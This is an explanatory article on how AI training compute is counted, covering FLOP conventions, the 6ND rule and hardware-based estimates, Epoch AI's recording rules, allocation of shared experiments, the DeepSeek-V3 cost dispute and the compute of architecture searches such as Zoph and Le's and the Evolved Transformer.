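# Which compute counts toward an AI model's total: final training, architecture search, hyperparameter tuning and inference

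## The parts of a compute total and how the final training run is counted

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips do to produce an AI model. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by combining it with a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, through multiplication and addition. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps to improve the outputs. Training compute is a rough measure of the resources that went into a model, and developers can calculate it before the model exists. Forecasters extrapolate its trend, and regulators use it to set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

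A single model can have several correct compute totals, depending on what is counted. Its developer has normally run searches and small experiments beforehand, discarded some runs, and perhaps used other models to write training text. After release, every answer to a user takes more computation. One analyst may count only the run that produced the released weights, while another also includes everything that led up to it. To use a total, a reader needs to know what work it covers and how it was obtained.

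### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Floating point is the usual way computers store numbers with a fractional part. A training total is a number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Authors use both "FLOPS" and "FLOPs" for either one, so readers have to tell from context which is meant.

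Some authors use a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) rounds this to 10^20, about 16% too high. OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used the unit, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) still gives its pre-training compute in it.

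Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, a multiply-add. Some papers and measuring software count that as one operation. Sevilla and colleagues count it as two, as chip makers do in their advertised speeds. Anyone who copies a figure in multiply-adds without doubling it halves the total.

Chips can also work with longer or shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the speed, but the usual rule counts every operation equally, however long the numbers are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry body of leading AI developers, defends this rule by arguing that the number of operations is the main driver of capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, adds that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic does only marginally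 better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations.

### What a total can include

| Part | What it is | Smallest total that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data | Final-run total |
| Post-training | Later training on example answers, human preferences or scored attempts at tasks | Final-run total |
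| Generated data | Running models to produce training material | Cumulative training total |
| Architecture search | Automated trial of many network designs to find a good one | Development total |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Trial of settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the batch size (how much data goes into each step) | Development total |
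| Trial runs | Training runs, usually small, made to learn what to do in the final one | Development total |
| Failed runs | Runs that crash, go wrong or end up discarded | Development total |
| Inference after release | Running the finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights | None |

The final-run total covers only the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that produced the released weights. The cumulative training total adds other compute that fed directly into those weights, such as the compute used to generate training data. The development total adds the searches, trial runs and failed runs for that model. R&D compute is all the compute a company uses for research and development in a period, across all its models. Some rows of the table overlap. A search for a good learning rate consists of trial runs, and one of those may crash, so anyone adding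 up the rows has to count each run only once.

Most published figures cover only the final run, partly because developers seldom disclose the rest. For years analysts could also treat pre-training as the whole final run. It made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research institute Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of pre-training, though they had to guess the batch size. This shortcut has since become less reliable. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 for post-training. A count that stops at pre-training omits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.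 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches Anthropic's and other companies' models to write code and solve science problems.

### Counting operations

The first method uses the network's design and the amount of training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. The arithmetic for each training token is as follows.

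1. In the forward pass, the network computes an output. Each weight multiplies one incoming number, and the network adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N for a network with N parameters.
2. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the error in the output to find out how each weight contributed to it. Every layer needs two calculations here: how the error changes with the layer's weights, and how it changes with the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so together they take 4N.
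3. The sum is 6N per token. Multiplying by D, the number of tokens that the network processes in training, gives the total. If the developer goes through the same data twice, each pass counts.

Compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), whose first author was the same Jared Kaplan. The derivation above follows the one in *CWM* (2025), a technical report from Meta. It leaves out the compute used to update the weights, which is normally negligible because developers process a large batch of data before each update. Sevilla and colleagues note that this compute is no longer negligible with small batches, and the backward pass then takes about three times as much compute as the forward pass in most layers. The first layer can take less because it needs no calculation for its inputs.

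Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 69,000 petaflop/s-days. This figure covers only pre-training, so a total for the final run would also have to include post-training.

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has parallel blocks in many of its layers and sends each token through only a few of them, so N must be the number of parameters used per token. If the example model had 800 billion parameters in all, using that number in the formula would give 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the correct total. Erben and colleagues point out that weights kept fixed during fine-tuning take four operations per token instead of six, because there is no need to calculate how to adjust them.

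The rule also leaves out some operations that involve no parameters. Transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, compare each token with others in the same text, a step called attention. For this step, *CWM* counts 6 × S × d × L training operations per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token) and L is the number of layers. A transformer of the usual proportions has about 12 × L × d² parameters (N), so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the rule's total. At a width of 12,000, this is about 6% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 90% for texts of 131,000.

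The simple rule stays fairly accurate because long texts are still a small part of most training. Llama 3.1 405B was trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. Even in this favorable case, the gap slightly exceeds the Frontier Model Forum's tolerance, which accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Detailed formulas also differ from one another. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6, but its attention term is twice as large as *CWM*'s. *CWM* halves the term because a model that processes text from left to right uses only half of the comparisons.

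For small models, the compute estimate can depend noticeably on how the vocabulary's parameters are counted. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it knows. These numbers are parameters, but looking one up takes no arithmetic. The original transformer, from the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, has 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's page on how it calculates compute, adds up the operations in each layer and gets 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. Putting all 213 million parameters into the simple rule gives 9.6 × 10^18, nearly 40% more, because the rule counts the embeddings as if they took arithmetic. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N altogether. That can make the estimate too low, since the last layer, which turns the network's result into a score for every token in the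 vocabulary, accounts for about a fifth of the forward pass in this model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) cites a finding by Porian and colleagues that ignoring these parameters and their operations can bias estimates for small models.

### Counting from hardware

The second method requires no knowledge of the network.

Compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

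Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the job achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because some calculations cannot start before others finish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, while Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. The cases that Sevilla and colleagues collected include OpenAI's GPT-3, at about 25%, and Google's LaMDA, at 56.5%.

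Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the example model's pre-training would take about 174,000 chip-days, such as 2,000 chips running for 87 days. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess a utilisation between 30% and 50% would estimate a total between 4.5 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The same formula can convert operations to chip-hours. Epoch AI uses it this way to estimate the cost of training runs by the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, assuming a pre-training utilisation of only 15–35%. At that utilisation, the example model would need between about 5 and 11 million chip-hours.

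The peak speed has to match the number format used in training. Epoch AI knows that MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100 chip. The developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic, and that alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

Totals based on measured utilisation can also differ in whether they include repeated operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The Frontier Model Forum excludes these repeated operations because they don't add to what the model can do. Epoch AI's database guide distinguishes model FLOP utilisation, which covers only the computation that goes into training the model, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which covers all the computation the chips perform.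 An analyst who multiplies by hardware FLOP utilisation therefore includes the repeated operations in the total.

### AlexNet counted both ways

AlexNet is an image classifier whose success in 2012 drew much of the field to neural networks trained on graphics chips. It applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its operations per image far exceed twice its number of parameters, and the 6 × N × D shortcut does not work. OpenAI's appendix starts instead from the number of multiply-adds in one forward pass:

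1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The 2 converts multiply-adds into operations and the 3 covers the forward and backward passes. (The appendix labels the 0.75 billion as "GFLOPS", which could mislead a reader into leaving out the 2.) For the hardware method, OpenAI took from the AlexNet paper that training lasted five to six days on two GTX 580 chips, and assumed a utilisation of 33%:

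2 chips × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI reports the results as 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying the printed factors gives about 0.0056 and 0.0057 because OpenAI rounded during the calculation.

Such close agreement is partly luck. The 33% utilisation figure came from OpenAI's general experience, not from measuring AlexNet. Sevilla and colleagues recommend 40% for networks other than large language models, which would change the hardware figure to about 0.0070. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. The two methods agree less closely for the other models OpenAI calculated both ways. For VGG, another image network, the operation count gives 0.098 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gives 0.12. For the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2, the figures are 0.30 and 0.25 respectively.

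Wider comparisons still suggest that estimates from chip-hours roughly agree with estimates from parameters and tokens. Sevilla and colleagues found that the two differed by at most a factor of 1.7 among the models they checked. Erben and colleagues found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 models from Epoch AI's database. For Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens. The developers of all these models published enough for both calculations, so the agreement is weak evidence about models whose developers publish almost nothing.

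Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because a hardware estimate usually depends on a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators. Developers may regard a model's design and dataset size as trade secrets, while chip numbers are less sensitive and a cloud provider could help confirm them. Chip records also cover unusual training procedures without needing a special formula. However, nobody can later separate the operations used for different techniques on the same chips.

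### How Epoch AI records a model

Many published compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, which lists 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them. Epoch AI uses the developer's reported figure when there is one. Otherwise it estimates compute with one of the two methods above, and if it lacks the details for either, it may infer compute from benchmark scores. It advises against using estimates inferred this way to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

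Its current rules for what goes into the number are these:

- Training compute includes pre-training, and also the pre-training of any base model that the developer used as a component.
- Fine-tuning compute has its own column. Epoch AI treats a phase as fine-tuning if the developers describe it so, or if they plainly took a pre-trained model into a separate phase of training.
- A multiply-add counts as two operations.
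- Operations count the same at every precision. For older models that worked in whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations.
- For mixture-of-experts models, only the active experts count.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with the guide to the database's fields, which defines training compute as "pretrain + finetune". Adding the main and fine-tuning columns may therefore count fine-tuning twice, while using only the main column may leave it out. Analysts can check the notes attached to a model's entry. Only 260 models have a figure in the fine-tuning column.

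Each entry has a confidence label that represents a 90% interval, which is within a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". For a recorded value of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, "Confident" means a range from 2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and "Speculative" means a range from about 2 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^26. An entry still counts as Confident if Epoch AI had to guess only the utilisation. GPT-4 is Speculative because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training. The label reflects whichever is least certain among compute, parameters and dataset size, so an entry with a reliable compute figure can still have a low-confidence label.

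Outside estimates of a recent model's training compute can still change by a factor of about four. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A follow-up on Twitter made clear that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of unpublished models, then revised an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models in the same thread. The earlier guess assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the simple rule. The new guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and it also assumes 16-bit instead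 of 8-bit arithmetic and lower utilisation. Anthropic has not published any of these inputs.

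## Choosing what to count, and why published totals leave out search

Which compute to count depends on the question. Compute used in abandoned experiments is of little help in predicting what a model can do, but an investor needs to include it when working out what the model cost to develop.

| Question | What to count | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model likely to be? | Final-run total, with any generated data listed beside it | Better methods get more out of the same compute |
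| What would it cost to repeat? | Cumulative training total | Assumes that the copier already knows the recipe |
| What did it cost to invent? | Development total, plus a share of research that served several models | The share depends on an accounting rule |
| Which of two methods is more efficient? | The same parts for both, including any search that a new user has to redo | Published settings can make the search unnecessary |
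| What is its environmental burden? | Development total plus inference after release | Energy matters here, and FLOP measure it poorly |
| Does a legal rule apply? | Whatever the rule lists | Rules differ |

Repeating a model usually takes much less compute than inventing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a company behind the leaders should be able to skip much of their experimentation. It can pick up ideas from publications and rumours, train on text from the leaders' models, or study how those models behave. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The compute needed to repeat a model therefore falls as knowledge spreads, even though the amount used to invent it is fixed. Even with a complete recipe, an exact repeat would take at least the cumulative training total, and it could take more if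 some runs are lost to crashes.

Chip-hours or money are a better measure of a search's cost than FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips stand idle between runs and while researchers look for bugs. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% utilisation this buys about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 20% only half as much. Converting a share of spending directly into a share of FLOP will therefore overstate the operations in the experiments.

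Energy raises a similar problem, since a chip waiting for data still draws power. An environmental estimate should start from chip-hours and power consumption where the developer has recorded them. It also needs a cut-off date, because inference keeps using energy for as long as people use the model.

### Reasons for stopping at the final run

One reason to count only the final run is that outsiders can often estimate its compute from a paper. For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training for an open mixture-of-experts model, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple rule. It also reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. That works out to about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. This utilisation is plausible, although DeepSeek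 did part of the work in 8 bits, for which the peak is higher. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and arrives at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reports for all stages.

Nobody could do this for the earlier experiments, because papers seldom list them. But the argument only holds for models whose developers publish the inputs. Even for V3, outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens, as Dario Amodei pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2018 post, runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. For Claude, outsiders have to guess the compute used in the final run as well as in the earlier experiments.

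A better reason for leaving out search is that final-run compute tracks capability. In 2018, OpenAI chose to measure compute per model, rather than chip speed or data centre size, because it seemed most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI also calls training compute a useful proxy for capabilities. Adding failed runs would make the proxy worse, because two developers could train identical models, one on the first attempt and the other on the tenth, and report different totals. A search does affect capability when it leads to a better design or learning rate, but the size of that effect depends on what the researchers found, and the amount of compute they used to find it is a poor guide.

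Heim and Koessler (2024) go further in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* and recommend that regulators count only pre-training compute. One reason is that scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and a model's prediction error, describe pre-training compute. Fine-tuning also added little compute, at most about 14% of the pre-training amount in the cases they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They also argue that developers adapt a model so many times that measuring every version would be impractical.

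The last of these arguments still applies to the many outside companies that adapt someone else's model. The other two have weakened with the growth of reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can be used to forecast how capable the model is after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. So if the aim is to predict capability, there are good reasons to leave out search but only weak ones to leave out post-training.

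Analysts leave out search because developers don't disclose how much compute it uses, but that doesn't justify the omission. Developers have little reason to publish numbers that nobody expects from them, though that may be changing. In 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log its workloads in chip-hours, including details such as the type of work, the chip and the model, and then publish a breakdown. A company-wide breakdown would still not show how much search went into any one model.

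The practice was never uniform, either. OpenAI's 2018 post includes an architecture search that trained 12,800 networks. OpenAI counted all of them as one result, which it estimated at 22 petaflop/s-days from the number of operations or 31 from the hardware used. For AlexNet, it counted a single training run.

### Reasons for counting more

A final-run total can make a method look more efficient than it is. Suppose method A needs 1 unit of compute for its final run, but only works after 50 trial runs of 0.1 units each to find the right settings. Method B needs 3 units for its final run and five such trials. A's final run uses a third as much compute as B's, but with the trials included, A uses 6 units and B uses 3.5. The fair comparison depends on whether the next user has to search again. If A's settings also work for other models and data, later users need only 1 unit each.

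Final-run totals also understate the cost of developing a new kind of model. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for only a minority of research compute spending. A newcomer would therefore budget far too little for a new kind of model by relying on published final-run figures. The same figures could be about right for a newcomer copying an existing model with a known recipe.

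### Dividing shared experiments among models

A wider count needs a rule for experiments that served several models. Suppose the developer of the example model, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, first spent 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP on a programme of experiments, then used the findings for the example model, a smaller one and a larger one, in that order. The table shows each model's pre-training compute plus its share of the programme under three rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

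| Model | Pre-training alone | All charged to the first model | Equal split | Split by training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Smaller model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.45 |
| Larger model | 21.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 24.15 |
| Sum | 30.0 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |

The example model's total ranges from 6.9 to 10.5 depending on the counting rule, even though the model and the experiments are the same. If a regulator counted shared experiments toward a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the model would cross it under only one of the three rules.

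Assigning all the experimental compute to the first model lets the developer calculate the total on release day and never revise it. However, it makes the later models appear to have needed less compute, and a developer could exploit it by releasing a minor model first. An equal split gives small and large models the same share, which raises the smaller model's total by 50%. The shares also change whenever the developer releases another model. A fourth model would have reduced each share from 1.5 to 1.125. Splitting in proportion to training compute avoids giving small models too large a share, but the developer cannot calculate the split until the last model is finished, and the largest model may not be the one that gained most from the experiments.

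There is also a case for counting the whole programme toward each model's total. If the developer had wanted only the smaller model, it might still have needed all the experiments, so 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the compute that model would have needed on its own. But adding such totals together would count the programme three times.

None of the rules is correct for every purpose. The simplest solution is to report the shared programme on a separate line and list the models that used it, so that readers can divide it as they like. Without that breakdown, an outsider can still set a limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies' role in AI regulation, notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound for any single job. Here the bound would be 34.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times the example model's pre-training compute.

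DeepSeek's models show how hard it can be to assign compute to a single model. V3 uses a memory-saving form of attention and a mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek had already tested in V2. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, reports that the form of attention alone took a team several months and many chip-hours to develop. Those experiments contributed to V2, V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason during V3's post-training. Adding the cumulative training totals of V3 and R1 could therefore count some work twice.

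### Principles for an accounting standard

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for standards that laws could rely on. They want such standards to be harder for companies to game, to avoid discouraging work that reduces risks, and to work the same way across companies and jurisdictions.

A developer can game a rule that counts only the run that produced the released weights. It can train a very large teacher model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller one. The released model then has a small total, although much of its ability comes from the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of this kind of distillation. A wider count prevents this, but if it includes safety tests and safety training, a developer just below a threshold has a reason to do less of them.

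Exempting safety work would remove that incentive, but many experiments improve both safety and capability. Someone would have to decide which ones qualify, and two companies with identical records could end up with different totals. Preventing gaming, protecting safety work and keeping the rules consistent can therefore conflict.

Casper and colleagues favour itemised reports over a single number, but they acknowledge that itemising adds to the regulatory burden and creates an information-security risk, since a detailed record of a company's training would be valuable to competitors. They treat basic research that serves many models as a grey area. An itemised report does not settle how to divide the compute for such research among those models, but it lets a regulator see how much of a total depends on that choice.

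### How readers misread DeepSeek-V3's training cost

The best-known dispute over what to count concerns a figure with a perfectly clear label. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives these training costs:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
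| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The dollar figure is a final-run total, since DeepSeek says it covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablations, which are trial runs where researchers remove or change one component to see its effect.

V3 got some attention in December 2024, but according to the newsletter Understanding AI, it did not seem like major news. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% in one day, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) attributes the fall to the news that V3 and R1 appeared to rival the best American models after training at a fraction of the cost. The cost table had already been public for a month, so it cannot have been the only cause.

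Amodei disputed the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The claim compares the final training run of one model with the total spending of several companies. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for training V3 and said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, Claude cost about five times as much as V3. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, and did not itemise Claude's cost either.

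Patel and colleagues compare the $6 million to the price of one item on a product's bill of materials. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set it up, had spent well over $500 million on hardware. This estimate is a useful correction, but it covers more than V3's development, because the two companies share the chips, use them for trading, inference and research as well as training, and can keep using them for later models. V3's total development cost is above $5.6 million, but DeepSeek has not published it.

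A similar confusion arose in September 2025, when DeepSeek put the training cost of R1 at $294,000. A Reuters report carried by CTV News set this beside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But the $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek did after it had the base model, V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on that model. Including V3's full training cost brings the total to about $5.9 million, or 20 times the headline figure. Reuters also reports that R1 was trained for 80 hours on 512 chips, which would cost about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the $294,000 must include other work or assume a higher price.

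The $6 million figure is still disputed. Huxiu's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (November 2026), an article on DeepSeek's latest funding round, described Silicon Valley podcasts in which speakers called the figure a misreading and suggested the real cost was hundreds of millions.

### What a published figure should state

Companies keep their financial accounts by shared standards, which lets investors compare them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute has no such standard, and that this makes it hard to audit. In the meantime, a published figure is usable if it comes with the following information:

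- **Model and period.** Name the exact version, and give a cut-off date if the total includes research or inference.
- **Scope.** List which parts the total includes and which it leaves out. Mark a part as "unknown" if nobody measured it, since a blank looks like zero.
- **Earlier models.** Say whether the total includes the training of a base model or of a teacher model that generated data.
- **Shared work.** Put it on its own line, or state the rule for dividing it.
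- **Unit.** For FLOP, say whether a multiply-add counts as two and whether repeated operations count. For chip-hours, name the chip and say whether the hours include idle time.
- **Method.** Say whether the figure comes from logs, a formula or a guess, and give the inputs, including utilisation.
- **Price.** For a cost in money, give the price per chip-hour. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts V3's training at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because its price works out at about $1.16 an hour.
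- **Uncertainty.** Give a range, and say what causes most of it.

DeepSeek's table meets most of the criteria on this list. Its main omission is the size of the excluded research, and even a rough range would have helped.

A small project shows how much detail is possible. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) breaks down a total of $7,703, of which $4,040 went on 2,020 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each and most of the rest on using DeepSeek's models. The researchers held the machines for longer than their jobs ran, but counted only the running time. They also say that chip use during a warm-up phase went unrecorded and that some early training jobs have no central log. To see how much those jobs might matter, they applied the average chip use they had measured to the whole period and got 2,146 chip-hours, about 6% more.

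A complete label for the example model fits in two sentences: "Pre-training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, calculated as 6 × 100 billion active parameters × 10 trillion tokens, counting a multiply-add as two operations and leaving out attention. The figure excludes post-training, generated data, searches, trial runs, failed runs and shared research, and may be about 10% too low for pre-training itself."

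## Counting architecture search

A network's architecture is its layout: how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Researchers mostly choose it by hand, through reasoning and trial and error. In architecture search, a program does the trial and error:

1. The program proposes a candidate design.
2. It trains a network of that design, usually for a short time or at a small size.
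3. It scores the network on data that the training did not use.
4. It uses the scores to propose better candidates, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times.
5. The developer trains the best few in full and keeps the winner.

Search compute = candidates × average compute per candidate + compute for proposing them + full training of the runners-up

If the developer releases the winner's weights, the winner's full training counts toward the final-run total. The development total includes everything in the formula.

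### The 12,800-network search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Google researchers Zoph and Le (2016) used a search to design an image classifier that rivalled the best human designs. The controller, a small neural network, proposes each design one choice at a time. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture), and which earlier layers feed into it. Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and tested it on 5,000 others. The reward was the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the controller's weights to make high-scoring choices more likely. The controller has only two layers of 35 units, so it uses negligible compute compared with the candidates.

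For its 2018 post, OpenAI counted the operations as follows:

12,800 networks × 50 passes × 50,000 images × 10 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

This is 22 petaflop/s-days. Each candidate took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a third of what AlexNet took. The hardware method gives 31 petaflop/s-days:

800 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP

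Both figures rest on uncertain inputs. With 45,000 training images instead of 50,000, the operation count drops to 20 petaflop/s-days. The 10 billion multiply-adds must be an average, because the candidates started at six layers and grew by two layers after every 1,600 networks. Later accounts also differ on how long the search ran. The survey *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days, as OpenAI does, but another survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve the hardware figure to about 16.

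Zoph and Le do not report how long they trained the winning network, only that they ran it "until convergence" after a small search for good settings. If training took 300 passes over the data at the average candidate's compute per image, it used 9 × 10^17 FLOP, and the architecture search used about 2,100 times as much. However, their most accurate network had extra filters, which raised its parameters from 7.1 million to 37.4 million. If its operations grew in proportion, the search used about 400 times as much compute as the final training. Under either estimate, nearly all the compute behind this network went into the search.

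### The dispute over the Evolved Transformer

The ratio is more certain for the Evolved Transformer because its developers later published measurements to correct a famous outside estimate.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a better version of the transformer for translating English into German. The search was evolutionary and had no controller. It kept a population of 100 designs, which initially included the original transformer. At each step, the program drew 30 designs at random, copied the best one with random changes, and trained and scored the copy. It then drew another 30 and deleted the worst of them.

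The program stopped weak candidates early to save compute. Every candidate trained for at least 60,000 steps. After the first 5,000 candidates, those that beat the population's average score could continue to 120,000 steps, and after another 5,000, the best could continue to 240,000. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates stopped at 60,000 steps. The search took 979 million steps in all, compared with 3.6 billion if every candidate had trained for 240,000. Training the top 20 designs in full, at 300,000 steps each, added less than 1% to the 979 million.

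That same year, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that the search had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2 equivalent, about five times what a car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. They multiplied the 979 million steps by the time and power that the large version of the original transformer needs per step on eight Nvidia P100 chips, and assumed an average data centre and the average American energy mix.

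Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The group worked mostly at Google and included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer. That gave them access to the measurements, and also an interest in a lower number. They corrected four assumptions:

| Assumption by Strubell and colleagues | What happened | Reduction |
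|---|---|---|
| Large version of the transformer | Base version, about a third the size | 2.3 times |
| 32,768 tokens per step, on eight chips | 4,096 tokens per step, on one chip | 8 times |
| P100 chips | Google's TPU v2 chips, which do more work per unit of energy | 3.3 times |
| Average data centre and energy mix | Google's data centre in Georgia | 1.4 times |

Only the first two rows affect a count of operations. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the search took 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. An estimate with both mistakes would be about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 19 times too high. The last two rows reflect where the search ran. Strubell and colleagues had modelled it on common hardware in an average data centre, which is a reasonable thing to estimate, but Google had used a different setup.

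The mistake about size was easy to make. Patterson and colleagues describe the smaller network as a proxy for the full task, and agree that the details were scattered over several subsections of the original paper. In that paper, So and colleagues also wrote that they could not find a good proxy task. They meant a task with less data or much shorter training, but a reader could think they meant that the search used full-size networks.

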